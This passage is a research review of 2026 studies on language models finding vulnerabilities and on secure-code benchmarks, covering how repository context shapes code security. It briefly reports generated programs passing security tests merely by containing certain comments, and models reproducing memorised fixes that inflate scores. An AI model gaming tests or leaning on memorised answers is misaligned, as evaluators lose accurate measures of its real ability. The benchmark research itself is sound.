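Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, compared models of very different strength on the same production program, which passes requests to language models. Its flaws weren't public at the time, so the models couldn't have memorised reports of them. An open-source harness called DeepSec selected about 150 files using text patterns, and an agent investigated them. The agent's model then rechecked its reports in a separate session, and another model reviewed those that survived. The researchers counted a new flaw as confirmed only if they had a working test of it on a local copy.

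They varied what four of the models received. A minimal prompt asked the agent to find vulnerabilities. A detailed prompt added a list of weakness types and advice on checking whether existing code already prevents the problem. In the main context condition, the agent got the detailed prompt and a summary, produced with CodeQL, of which functions call each other, where outside data enters and which sensitive operations that data might reach. The table shows the number of confirmed flaws, averaged over two runs, with the share of false or unresolved reports in brackets.

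| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and CodeQL context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 (10.0%) | 86.5 (6.5%) | 80.0 (5.3%) |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 (18.4%) | 91.5 (11.2%) | 87.0 (18.3%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 (13.3%) | 71.5 (28.4%) | 42.0 (29.4%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 (32.3%) | 21.0 (20.8%) | 25.5 (32.9%) |

Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise the difference between the minimal prompt and the CodeQL condition. The number of confirmed flaws rose by 96% for Gemma, the smallest model, by 38% for GLM and by 20% for Composer, but did not rise for GPT-5.5. They conclude that weaker models benefit most, but acknowledge that this comparison changes the prompt as well as the context. With the CodeQL context, Gemma found more flaws than with the detailed prompt alone, but the other three models found fewer.

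That doesn't establish that the context did harm, because the runs with the detailed prompt alone came from a separate part of the study, and GLM and Composer seem to have done much more work in them. GLM's runs cost about $71 each with the detailed prompt alone and $24 with CodeQL context, and Composer's cost $20 and $5. GPT-5.5's runs cost about the same in both conditions. It found 91 and 82 flaws with the detailed prompt and 78 and 82 with the added context, which is within the normal variation between runs.

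A smaller test on C and C++ code suggests the opposite. The researchers tested the same four models on 21 files with known flaws, both with and without context from CodeQL. Each model found one or two more flaws with the context, which raised the combined total from 43 to 49 out of a possible 84. These gains are small, and the models did not have to find the flawed file themselves.

Galea Curmi and Wilde also compared giving the agent a call graph, a map of which functions call which, with letting it query the graph. All four models found more flaws when given the graph. GPT-5.5 found 91.0 flaws with the graph and 77.5 with the query tool, even though it used the tool in every batch of files. Gemma used the tool in only 3 of 32 batches in each run. For the three models other than GPT-5.5, the gap was between 2.5 and 6 flaws, so chance could explain some of it. But the result fits the memory-leak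 experiment, in which agents did better when given a list than when they searched for the same information.

### How much does one search miss?

In a broader comparison, Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and harness twice each, using the detailed prompt. Together they found 265 confirmed flaws in the one project. The best combination, which used GLM-5.3, found 160 of them over its two runs, and 38 flaws were each found by only one model. A single run typically found 68% to 91% of what the same model found in two. An empty report from an agent is therefore weak evidence that a project is safe.

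Price did not predict performance well. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 106 confirmed flaws at 11 cents each, while GPT-5.5 averaged 87 at $1.25 each. These costs exclude the later review and testing.

When models rechecked their own reports, they removed false ones but also discarded some that described real flaws. The later review judged 680 of the explicitly rejected reports true and 541 false. Many of the true ones duplicated reports that the model had kept. Counting each flaw once, the models lost about 10% of the real flaws they had found.

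Even a search of the whole repository can miss relevant context. A company may run the program behind a separate login system or a network filter that blocks the attack, and neither would appear in the source code. Galea Curmi and Wilde note that maintainers may also knowingly accept some of the risks. The researchers therefore treat their results as flaws in the code, not as a measure of the danger to a particular installation.

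### Results in practice

GPT-4o's poor results on JitVul don't indicate what models can do in late 2026. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Anthropic has also used its models to search widely used software through Project Glasswing, a programme that began in April 2026.

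*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, is highly critical of the programme but still counts 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic. The real total is probably higher, because only findings in open-source projects are visible from outside. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that participating companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without the fixes appearing in Anthropic's figures.

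It is much harder to say how many of the other findings are real. Anthropic reported 37,966 findings by 2 November 2026 and listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the listed ones as follows:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
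| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

People have to check each report and write a repair, so the small number of fixes doesn't mean that the remaining findings are false. In October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, so the label "reported" isn't evidence that a finding is real.

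Anthropic gives a true positive rate of 94.2%, which VulnCheck questions because it is unclear how Anthropic counted duplicates and withdrawn findings. Results were much less favourable for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Poireault reports that Stenberg confirmed six as low-severity flaws and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. One project can't establish the overall rate, and curl may have few serious flaws left after years of scrutiny, but Stenberg still had to review all 34 reports to find the six flaws.

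## What do repository-level benchmarks find about generated code?

Since 2025, researchers have built several benchmarks that test agents on writing new code in a repository. In a typical task, the model has to write a missing part of a real project at a place where a programmer once made a security mistake. The best models now produce working code for 80–90% of these tasks, but the highest secure pass rates in tests published in September and October 2026 were between 25% and 46%, depending on the tasks and the prompt.

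### How a flaw becomes a task

Shen, Dilgren and colleagues (2025), in *SecRepoBench*, turned 318 flaws from 27 C and C++ projects into tasks. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source programs on huge numbers of varied inputs and records the ones that cause a crash. One task is from the spelling checker hunspell, which used a number to pick a character out of a word without checking that the word was long enough. The developers fixed this by adding the check. Shen and colleagues prepared each task as follows:

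1. They took the project as it stood after the fix and identified the smallest complete pieces of code that covered the developers' change.
2. They removed those pieces. If the change was only a security check, they removed some neighbouring code too, because a gap that small would hint at what was missing.
3. They had GPT-4o describe what the vulnerable and repaired versions had in common, then edited out any security instructions by hand.
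4. They renamed a local variable to make it harder for a model to repeat a memorised file.
5. They confirmed that the recorded input crashed the project with the old code but not with the repaired code, and that at least one of the developers' own tests ran the function.

The model under test then fills the gap. The researchers build the whole project, run the developers' tests, and rerun the input that caused the original crash.

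In the hunspell task, security depends on one condition. With invented names, the two versions look something like this:

```
exploitable:  if (word[i] == letter) ...
secure:       if (i < length(word) && word[i] == letter) ...
```

A five-letter word has positions 0 to 4, so if `i` is 9, the exploitable version reads memory beyond the end of the word. OpenAI's o3 left out the bounds check when it worked from a fixed prompt. When it worked as an agent, it could open the code that used the number, but it still left out the check and wrote a program that was correct but exploitable.

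This procedure requires a fix that changes only one function, so it excludes flaws whose repair spans several functions. It also requires a project that still builds and a test that runs the function. Shen and colleagues started from a collection of more than 5,000 flaws, most of which didn't become tasks.

### How the benchmarks differ

SusVibes, the benchmark introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), removes much more code. It starts from the version just before a security fix, and an agent deletes the whole feature that contained the flaw. A second agent writes a request for the feature, and a third checks that the request covers everything in the repaired version. If it doesn't, the agents remove more code and write a new request. The reference solutions average 175 lines, and solutions are judged using the security tests that the developers added with their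 fix. The benchmark first had 200 Python tasks and now has 186.

A project may change a lot between when someone introduces a flaw and when developers fix it. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore give the agent the original programmer's task, starting from the code as it was just before the flaw. To find that version, they ran the exploit on candidate versions until they had one where it worked and a preceding one where it didn't. They could do this for only 254 of 4,993 flaws, and 105 became tasks. The benchmark, formerly called SecureAgentBench, covers memory errors in C and C++.

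The benchmark runs an exploit to test for the original flaw and uses the static analyser Semgrep to look for new ones. Chen and colleagues call code "suspicious" if only Semgrep flags it. They inspected 120 flagged programs and found that 11% were vulnerable, 39% could be dangerous under certain conditions, and 50% were false alarms.

*A.S.E* relies entirely on static analysis. Its 120 tasks come from 40 CVEs in web projects, plus two altered variants of each, so it has fewer than 120 independent problems. Its developers kept only CVEs that existing analysers could detect in the lines changed by the fix, and wrote a rule for each that traces untrusted data to the dangerous operation. These rules should detect the original flaws well, but they can miss other flaws in the generated code. *A.S.E* also has no functional tests, as Yu and colleagues point out, so code that rejects every request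 can look secure.

*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its flaws from CodeQL scans of 532 popular Java projects rather than from CVEs. The scans produced more than 20,000 warnings, from which GPT-4.1 and human experts selected 105 real flaws in functions with working tests. Log injection accounts for 56% of the flaws. When a model rewrites a function, CodeQL scans the new version and a panel of language models reviews any warnings.

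The panel raised precision from 45% to 82% on 89 warnings that the researchers had checked by hand, and it kept 98% of the real flaws. That 98% covers only flaws that CodeQL had flagged, so it doesn't measure how many flaws CodeQL misses in newly written code.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LSCBench, the newest of these benchmarks, which has three tasks for each of 150 flaws in seven languages. In the smallest task, the model fills in the functions that contained the flaw. In the next, it writes the whole file, and in the largest, it rebuilds a section of the repository, usually up to about 8,000 lines. The benchmark then runs hidden attacks on the finished program. Wu and colleagues wrote these attacks themselves after finding that a program could pass some existing security tests just by containing certain comments.

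The table gives the best secure result on each benchmark, with the functional pass rate of the same model or agent. SWE-agent and OpenHands are open-source harnesses.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Existing code available to the model | Security judge | Best result | Functional | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A.S.E* | 120, in five web languages | Extracts chosen by text similarity | Static rules for each CVE | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, August 2025 | Not tested | Overall score of 52.8 out of 100 |
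| SecRepoBench, by Shen and colleagues | 318, in C and C++ | Five similar functions, or the whole repository for agents | Input that crashed the original | OpenHands with o3, April 2026 | 76.4% | 53.5% |
| RealSec-bench, by Wang and colleagues | 105, in Java | None in the basic test, retrieved extracts in others | CodeQL and language models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (functional), January 2026 | 16.2% | Below 8% for every model |
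| SecureVibeBench, by Chen and colleagues | 105, in C and C++ | Whole repository before the flaw | Exploit and Semgrep | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, late 2025 | 46.7% | 23.8% |
| SusVibes, by Zhao and colleagues | 186, in Python | Whole repository without the feature | Developers' security tests | SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, 2026 version | 37.1% | 12.9% |
| LSCBench, by Wu and colleagues | 450, in seven languages | Whole repository without the removed code | Hidden attacks | Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, October 2026 | About 90% | 25.1% |

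The overall score for *A.S.E* combines security, code quality and consistency, so it isn't a secure pass rate. For RealSec-bench, Wang and colleagues report a secure pass rate below 6% in their introduction but no higher than 8% in their results. The rate could not have exceeded about 16%, because even the best model wrote working code for only 17 of the 105 tasks.

In the SusVibes results that Zhao and colleagues emphasise, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest functional pass rate, 57.0%. Its secure pass rate was 11.8%, so 79% of its working solutions were insecure.

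None of these figures shows that models write less secure code than people do, because the researchers chose places where a programmer had already written insecure code. The original human code would have a secure pass rate of about 0%. Like CyberSecEval's tasks, these are not typical of ordinary work. LSCBench's tasks are even less typical, because Wu and colleagues favoured CVEs with large fixes in large projects.

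### Scores from the second half of 2026

The models in the first SusVibes results are now old. Endor Labs, which sells a security tool for coding agents, tests newer models on the benchmark's original 200 tasks and publishes a leaderboard. It tells the agents to follow security best practices and excludes a few tasks whose security tests require details that nobody could be expected to guess. The published percentages are consistent with 179 scored tasks.

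By the end of May 2026, the highest secure pass rate in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was 24.0%, for GPT-5.5 in the code editor Cursor. On 4 September, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported 37.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Four days later, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reported 36.9% for the same model, a difference of one task, and 34.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

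| Date in 2026 | Agent and model | Functional | Secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| 25 April | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| 30 May | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4% | 20.7% | 27% |
| 8 September | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| 8 September | Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
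| 8 September | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| 8 September | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |

With 179 tasks, a secure pass rate of 35% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the top three in September are too close to rank, but the rise since April is probably real. GPT-5.5 already had a functional pass rate of 85%, so most of that rise came from safer code, with little gain in working code. Kabanov's security figures from July roughly match these results.

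One of the tasks that only Fable 5.1 solved securely shows why access to the repository can matter. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, offers its error log at a web address. The original code served the log as a static file. The web server skips the login check for static files, so anyone on the network could read the log, but the code looks harmless to a programmer who doesn't know this. According to Compagna, the agent noticed the problem after reading the login code and the code for static files, and wrote a version that requires a login.

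### Remembered answers

The fixes for these flaws are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Endor Labs looks for signs that an agent recalled a fix or found it in the project's history, and removes confirmed cases from the score. This lowers Opus 5's secure pass rate from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%, which puts Fable 5.1 ahead of Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra had no confirmed cases.

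The lower scores are probably a little too low, because a model gets no credit for a task when it has memorized the fix, even if it might have been able to work it out. The higher scores certainly overstate how well a model would do on new code.

Memorisation can also make a model's code less secure. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues examined 20 failed attempts by each of six models and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. Memorisation can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on which version of the code the model memorised.

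Shen and colleagues found some word-for-word copies of the original code before they renamed variables and none afterwards. But renaming may not stop a model from remembering the idea behind a fix. In 12 of Fable 5.1's 17 confirmed cases on SusVibes, the model recalled the structure of the fix and then wrote it differently.

### Do scores on short tasks carry over?

Models usually score much lower on repository tasks than on short ones. About 70% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's working code was secure on CWEval's short functions. On SusVibes in March 2026, the same model running in Cursor had a functional pass rate of 73.2% and a secure pass rate of 15.1%, so only 21% of its working code was secure. GPT-5 had a secure pass rate of 53.8% on BaxBench and 39.3% on SecRepoBench. A model's score on short tasks is therefore a poor estimate of how often its code will be secure in a large project.

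It is less clear that the ranking of models changes between benchmarks. Shen and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini did better than DeepSeek-V3 and a newer version of GPT-4o on BaxBench but worse on SecRepoBench. But all four had secure pass rates between 20.1% and 22.6% on SecRepoBench, a spread of about eight tasks out of 318, which could easily be due to chance.

*A.S.E* reports that an OpenAI model with excellent results on short snippets fell behind many others on its repository-level tasks. But the snippet benchmark and *A.S.E* also use different judges and test for different types of flaw, and either difference could change how the models rank.

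Other results suggest that some of the ranking carries over. GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller gap between its functional and secure pass rates than Gemini 3.1 Pro on CWEval, and a larger share of its working code was secure on SusVibes. GPT-5.6 Sol and the original Claude Fable 5 also had similar secure pass rates on two repository-level benchmarks: 24.7% and 25.1% on LSCBench, and 20.1% and 19.6% on SusVibes.

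The harness can affect scores as much as the model does. In April 2026, according to Endor Labs, GPT-5.5 had a functional pass rate of 84.9% in Cursor but 62.6% in Codex. Its secure pass rates were much closer, at 24.0% and 22.4%. Repository-level rankings therefore compare combinations of model and harness, and the order may change with a different harness.

### Do security reminders help?

Adding a sentence that asked for secure code made little difference on short functions. It had a much larger effect on LSCBench in the autumn of 2026, when Wu and colleagues reran four models with one added sentence asking for code that was secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

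| Model | Secure, no reminder | Secure, with reminder | Change in functional pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol produced 97 additional secure solutions in 450 tasks. These models could evidently write many of the defences but didn't unless prompted to.

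SusVibes results are more pessimistic, partly because the basic prompt already contains a general security reminder. Zhao and colleagues tested two stronger forms of help with Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent. When the agent first had to list possibly relevant weaknesses, secure solutions rose from 22 to 27 out of 186, but working ones fell from 106 to 93. When the researchers named the correct type of weakness, the agent produced 28 secure solutions and 103 working ones. These gains of five or six secure solutions could be due to chance.

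The agent's own lists were also poor. It named about seven types of weakness per task, although a task usually had only one correct type. Even for the tasks it solved securely, it included only 67% of the correct types.

Older models sometimes did worse with more detailed advice. In RealSec-bench, Wang and colleagues added five general rules for secure coding to their prompts. This helped some models, but others wrote more code that didn't compile.

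Kabanov got a gain of only 1 to 8 points from a general instruction, which is harder to reconcile with the results of Wu and colleagues. The stronger wording on LSCBench and the difference in tasks may each explain some of the gap. Until someone tries the same instruction on both benchmarks, it would be a mistake to expect a gain of 20 points in other projects.

A general reminder to write secure code works best when the defence is standard practice. With the reminder, three of the four models had secure pass rates of about 50% for memory errors, unsafe file paths and deserialisation, in which a program turns stored data back into objects and an attacker can plant harmful ones. The rates stayed very low for information exposure and for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server contact an address the attacker chooses. To prevent these, the model has to know which data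 is private or which addresses are allowed, and the reminder doesn't include that information.

### Do retrieval and agents mainly improve correctness?

Shen and colleagues compared models that received five retrieved functions with agents that could explore the whole repository. On average, the agents raised the functional pass rate by 18.3 points and the secure pass rate by 13.7 points. The researchers conclude that agents improve correctness more than security.

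The agents raised the share of programs that worked by more percentage points than the share that were both working and secure. The two gains would be equal only if the number of working but exploitable programs stayed the same while the number of working programs rose. A fairer measure is the percentage of working code that was secure. The agents produced much more working code, and by this measure it was about as secure as the code the models wrote without them. Calculated from the published scores and averaged over the 15 combinations of agent and model, 64% of working code was secure without an agent and 67% with one.

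Results for individual combinations of model and harness vary widely around the average. With GPT-5, the harness OpenHands raised the functional pass rate from 54.1% to 79.6%, but the share of working code that was secure fell from 73% to 64%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the harness Aider raised that share from 60% to 81% but barely increased the amount of working code. Shen and colleagues found that this agent added many checks, some unnecessary, and that 21% of its programs didn't compile.

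Besides reading more code, agents can often compile a program, run tests and correct their mistakes, which improves correctness. But ordinary tests rarely reveal security flaws, so an agent that works until those tests pass usually gets no signal that a security check is missing.

In RealSec-bench, Wang and colleagues tried three ways of retrieving extra code: by shared words, by similarity of meaning, and by tracing the path of the data involved in the flaw. Retrieval on its own improved correctness for some models but hardly changed security. The traced code often did worse than code chosen by shared words, perhaps because it left out what the model needed to make the function work.

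However, this benchmark could easily miss a modest improvement in security, because it recorded at most eight secure solutions in 105 tasks. Yu and colleagues provide better evidence. They varied the context while keeping the tasks fixed, and used an exploit to test whether the code was secure. They also found a larger gain in correctness than in security.

### What makes the scores so low?

A repository task usually comes with more existing code than a ten-line prompt and asks for more new code. The judge and the types of flaw tested are often different as well. Any of these differences could explain a lower score.

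Secure pass rates on LSCBench vary widely by type of flaw. The six models averaged 34% for memory errors, 24% for injection, 18% for access control and under 1% for information exposure. With the same judge and method of building tasks, a benchmark with only the access-control and information-exposure tasks would therefore give these models 14%, compared with 34% for one with only the memory-error tasks. Many defences against memory errors are local checks that a careful programmer adds anyway, while access control often depends on a rule that the task description doesn't state.

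OpenHands also had a lower secure pass rate when the task was larger. SecRepoBench and SecureVibeBench both use memory errors from OSS-Fuzz and test for the original flaw with a recorded attack. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands had a secure pass rate of 43.7% on SecRepoBench, where it had to fill a gap in one function, and 19.0% on SecureVibeBench, where it had to carry out a written request that could involve several files. With GPT-5, the rates were 51.3% and 17.1%.

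Semgrep, the additional judge on SecureVibeBench, explains only a small part of the drop, since on average 4.9% of solutions were marked suspicious because of Semgrep alone. Most of the drop probably comes from code that didn't work. OpenHands produced working solutions for an average of 38% of tasks on SecureVibeBench, compared with 68% on SecRepoBench, although the sets of models differed. SecureVibeBench is also strict, counting a solution as working only if its results match those of the human programmer's version on every test.

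OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 had functional pass rates of 53.2% on SusVibes and 66.4% on SecRepoBench. Its results differed more on security. Only 22% of its working code was secure on SusVibes, compared with 64% on SecRepoBench, even though only the SusVibes prompt included a security reminder.

The programming language is unlikely to explain the gap, because the models on LSCBench did equally well in C and Python, at about 30%. The types of flaw probably explain part of it, since SusVibes covers 79 types of weakness, many of them unrelated to memory. Overly strict tests explain little of it. Even if no agent could pass any of the 21 tasks that Endor Labs excluded, leaving them out would raise a secure pass rate of 12% to only about 13%.

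LSCBench provides the best test of the effect of task size, because each flaw appears in a small, a medium and a large task, and the same kind of judge scores all three. Every model's functional pass rate fell as the tasks grew, but the secure pass rate was no lower in the largest tasks than in the smallest. Writing more code therefore doesn't by itself make the result less secure. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the largest tasks, where nearly a third of its solutions worked and were secure.

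A model that avoided a flaw at one size didn't always avoid it at the others, though. Even the best model produced secure solutions at all three sizes for only 12% of the flaws. If success at each size were independent, a model with a 25% success rate would succeed at all three less than 2% of the time. So success depends partly on the flaw, but also on how much of the program the model has to write.

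This comparison can't isolate the effect of a longer context, because the largest tasks also remove the most existing code and have less detailed descriptions. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model designing a whole section can choose its own checks, while one filling a gap tends to follow the surrounding structure and recreate the original flaw. That would fit the results, but the less detailed descriptions could also have contributed.

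Loading too much code sometimes makes an agent fail outright. In one SecureVibeBench task, Aider loaded 13 files at once, exceeded Claude Sonnet 4.5's 200,000-token limit and produced nothing. OpenHands and SWE-agent used the same model but opened files gradually, and both solved the task securely. Failures like Aider's lower the functional pass rate, but they provide little evidence about whether a model writes secure code when all the relevant code fits in its context.

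## Which surrounding code makes generated code more or less secure?

To measure how much the surrounding code affects security, an experiment must change only the generation context and keep the task, the model and the judge the same. Two experiments from November 2026 do this. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu and colleagues varied which parts of a project the model received and how much of it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues mainly varied whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. In both, the generated code was more secure when the project code contained a relevant check, and less secure when it contained similar code without one.

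### A check that another file already had

The image software libjpeg-turbo includes cjpeg, a program that converts pictures to JPEG and has a separate reader for each input format. In CVE-2021-20205, a GIF with a width of zero makes the GIF reader divide by zero. Red Hat's *CVE-2021-20205* describes the result as a denial of service that affects only cjpeg, not the library that other programs use.

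The reader for Targa, another image format, already had the missing check. Bossen (2014), in *Check image size when reading targa file*, made it stop with an error when this condition holds:

```
width == 0 || height == 0
```

Six years later, Commander (2021) added the same condition to the GIF reader in *cjpeg*. It was added in two places because a GIF file gives one size for the whole picture and another for each image inside it.

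Yu and colleagues took the version before this fix, removed the code that reads the GIF's dimensions, and had models rewrite it. The task description didn't mention zero. Given any of four selections of project code that lacked such a check, GPT-5.4 wrote code that passed every functional test but failed on a zero-width GIF in every run. A fifth selection included the Targa reader's check, which GPT-5.4 reproduced, and the code was secure in every run. That selection came from a search for similar code, which could just as easily have returned a reader without the check.

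### The same tasks with different context

Yu and colleagues built CASE-Bench, a benchmark of 145 tasks from 144 CVEs in 51 projects. They confirmed that each project's functional tests passed on both the vulnerable and the patched version, and that the exploit worked only on the vulnerable one. For 143 tasks, a reviewer who hadn't seen the patch wrote a different secure solution that passed all the checks. Code can therefore pass without resembling the original fix.

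Every prompt contains the task description and the file with the gap. Yu and colleagues compared this minimum with 18 other conditions, running six models three times on each task, for 2,610 programs per condition. Eleven of the conditions are methods from research or existing tools that select code to help a model write working programs. The table shows two of these and the main alternatives.

| Added to the prompt | Average tokens added | Functional | Secure | Correct but exploitable |
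|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (target file alone) | 0 | 56.9% | 12.6% | 44.3% |
| A general security reminder | 0 | 55.1% | 13.9% | 41.2% |
| Security code from an unrelated project | 3,900 | 56.2% | 12.9% | 43.3% |
| As much of the repository as fits in 128,000 tokens | 118,000 | 60.9% | 12.1% | 48.8% |
| Similar code from several searches (ProCC-Multi) | 7,700 | 65.1% | 14.9% | 50.2% |
| Code selected by Claude Code | 7,200 | 63.8% | 16.3% | 47.5% |
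| Retrieved code and advice from vulnerability databases (CodeGuarder) | 7,500 | 58.8% | 16.8% | 42.0% |
| Data-flow slice with its guards | 4,100 | 61.2% | 18.1% | 43.1% |
| Hand-annotated relevant code | 2,700 | 62.3% | 24.8% | 37.5% |

Adding 118,000 tokens of the repository produced about 104 more working programs than the target file alone, but 13 fewer secure ones. The hand-annotated code, about a fortieth of that length, nearly doubled the secure pass rate. Longer context helped the models write working code, but most of what they needed for security was in a few short pieces.

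None of the 11 general-purpose methods changed the secure pass rate significantly. Their effects ranged from a loss of 1.1 percentage points to a gain of 3.7, while the functional pass rate rose by up to 8.2 points. Wang and colleagues had already found that functionality improved more than security in Java. ProCC-Multi produced the most working code, but 72% of the additional working code was exploitable.

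The data-flow slice was the only automatic method with a statistically significant gain over the target file alone. It doesn't use the CVE or the patch. An analyser builds the slice as follows:

1. It finds the untrusted values that reach the gap, and the sensitive operations that use its result.
2. It collects the paths between them, up to two calls away, with the conditions that decide whether execution continues.
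3. In web applications, it also connects each request to the form that sends it, and treats an early exit after a failed permission check as a guard.
4. It adds the shortest paths first, up to 8,000 tokens. If it finds no path, it adds nothing.

The slice gained 5.5 points, 45% of the gain from the hand-annotated code. Its lead over the security reminder and the unrelated security code was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But those two controls barely changed the results, so a general hint that security matters is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

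Yu and colleagues also sorted the tasks by what a secure solution requires. The figures below are percentage-point changes in the secure pass rate compared with using the target file alone.

| What a secure solution needs | Tasks | Code selected by Claude Code | Data-flow slice | Hand-annotated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generic defence | 41 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| A function from the project | 67 | +6.4 | +6.8 | +14.8 |
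| A rule specific to the project | 37 | +0.8 | +7.4 | +17.0 |

Surrounding code makes little difference when a generic bounds check is enough, since the model can write one without an example. It matters most when security depends on a rule that exists only in the project, such as a permission rule in a central module. Ordinary retrieval rarely finds such a rule because it searches for code that resembles the code to be filled in, and the rule usually doesn't. Retrieval is more likely to return similar code that is still insecure.

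### One change at a time

The methods in the table differ in length, order and content, so comparing them can't establish which of these matters. Yu and colleagues therefore changed one thing in a context, using three of the six models.

They first varied the amount of code. With a method that retrieves similar code, the secure pass rate rose from 13.5% for the target file alone to 16.6% with up to 8,000 tokens, then fell to 14.6% with up to 32,000. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the share of contexts containing an insecure exemplar rose from 41% to 90%. Those shares must refer to the 74 tasks whose projects contain an insecure exemplar, because those tasks are only 51% of the total.

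The fall from 16.6% to 14.6% is about 26 programs out of 1,305, which could be due to chance. Also, a correlation with insecure exemplars wouldn't prove that the exemplars caused it. The next edits test the causes directly.

Starting from the hand-annotated code, Yu and colleagues removed one type of safeguard at a time:

| Safeguard removed | Change in secure pass rate |
|---|---|
| Project function that performs the operation safely | −8.1 points |
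| Function that validates the input | −6.7 points |
| Rule that defines what is allowed | −5.2 points |
| Conditions that callers have to meet | −3.9 points |

Removing a safeguard also shortens the prompt and moves the rest of the code. To rule out those effects as the cause of the drop in security, the researchers replaced each safeguard with irrelevant code of the same length in the same place. The secure pass rate still fell by 3.6 to 7.7 points, so nearly all of the loss came from the missing content.

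Of the secure programs that were lost, between 56% and 62% became correct but exploitable, and the rest stopped working. A safe project function also shows the model how to do the job, so it helps the model write working code as well as secure code. Adding missing safeguards to the code selected by Claude Code raised the secure pass rate by 5.9 points. Removing the guards from the data-flow slice reduced the slice's gain from 6.0 points to 1.2.

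Next, they inserted one insecure example from the same project into the hand-annotated code and left the safeguard in place. The share of programs that were correct but exploitable rose by 6.3 points, or about 42 of 666 programs. Irrelevant code of the same length in the same position raised it by only 0.6 points. Both versions still showed how to do the task safely, so the extra exploitable programs came mostly from the insecure example. Insecure examples are usually working code, so they may have helped some programs pass functional tests they would otherwise have failed. The secure pass rate may therefore have fallen by less than 6.3 points.

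Making the context longer had little effect when the safeguards stayed near the beginning. Appending 2,000 to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the end raised the exploitable share by at most 0.9 points. Moving a safeguard to the middle did more harm in longer contexts, lowering the secure pass rate by 0.6 points at 4,000 tokens and by 5.9 points at 64,000. In practice, longer contexts also bring in more insecure examples.

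The last edit gave the safeguard a neutral name throughout the project. This lowered the secure pass rate by 3.1 points overall, by 4.6 on web tasks and by 1.2 on memory-safety tasks. Models seem to recognise some safeguards partly by names such as `check_permission`. Names matter less for memory checks because these are often comparisons visible in the code.

### Secure and insecure versions of the same project

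Sun and colleagues tested newer models, working as agents, on 20 memory-safety flaws from five C and C++ projects. They found code elsewhere in each project that did something similar to the code the agent had to write. They then prepared two versions of the project, one with the needed check in the similar code and one without it, and kept the task, description and exploit the same.

One task, from the smart card software OpenSC, is to add a two-byte identifier to the end of a file path. The code for another type of card does much the same thing. When that code contained a bounds check, GPT-5.6 Sol added one too. When that code had no check, GPT-5.6 Sol read the same file and wrote code without one.

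Across all 20 tasks, 91% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs were secure in the secure version of the project and 42% in the insecure version. For the five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, this gap ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.

These effects are much larger than those in CASE-Bench, partly because of the design. Switching versions both removes a safeguard and adds an insecure example, whereas Yu and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Sun and colleagues also chose only tasks with closely similar code elsewhere in the project, so an agent always had something to imitate. Of the 804 flaws they screened by automatic text matching, 253 had such a match. The 35 points therefore apply to tasks with a close precedent, not to programming in general.

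Their check that the code worked was also weak, because the program only had to build. Code that did nothing could count as secure if the exploit didn't crash it. This probably makes the scores too high, but it could explain the gap only if agents wrote much more broken code in the secure version of the project, which seems unlikely.

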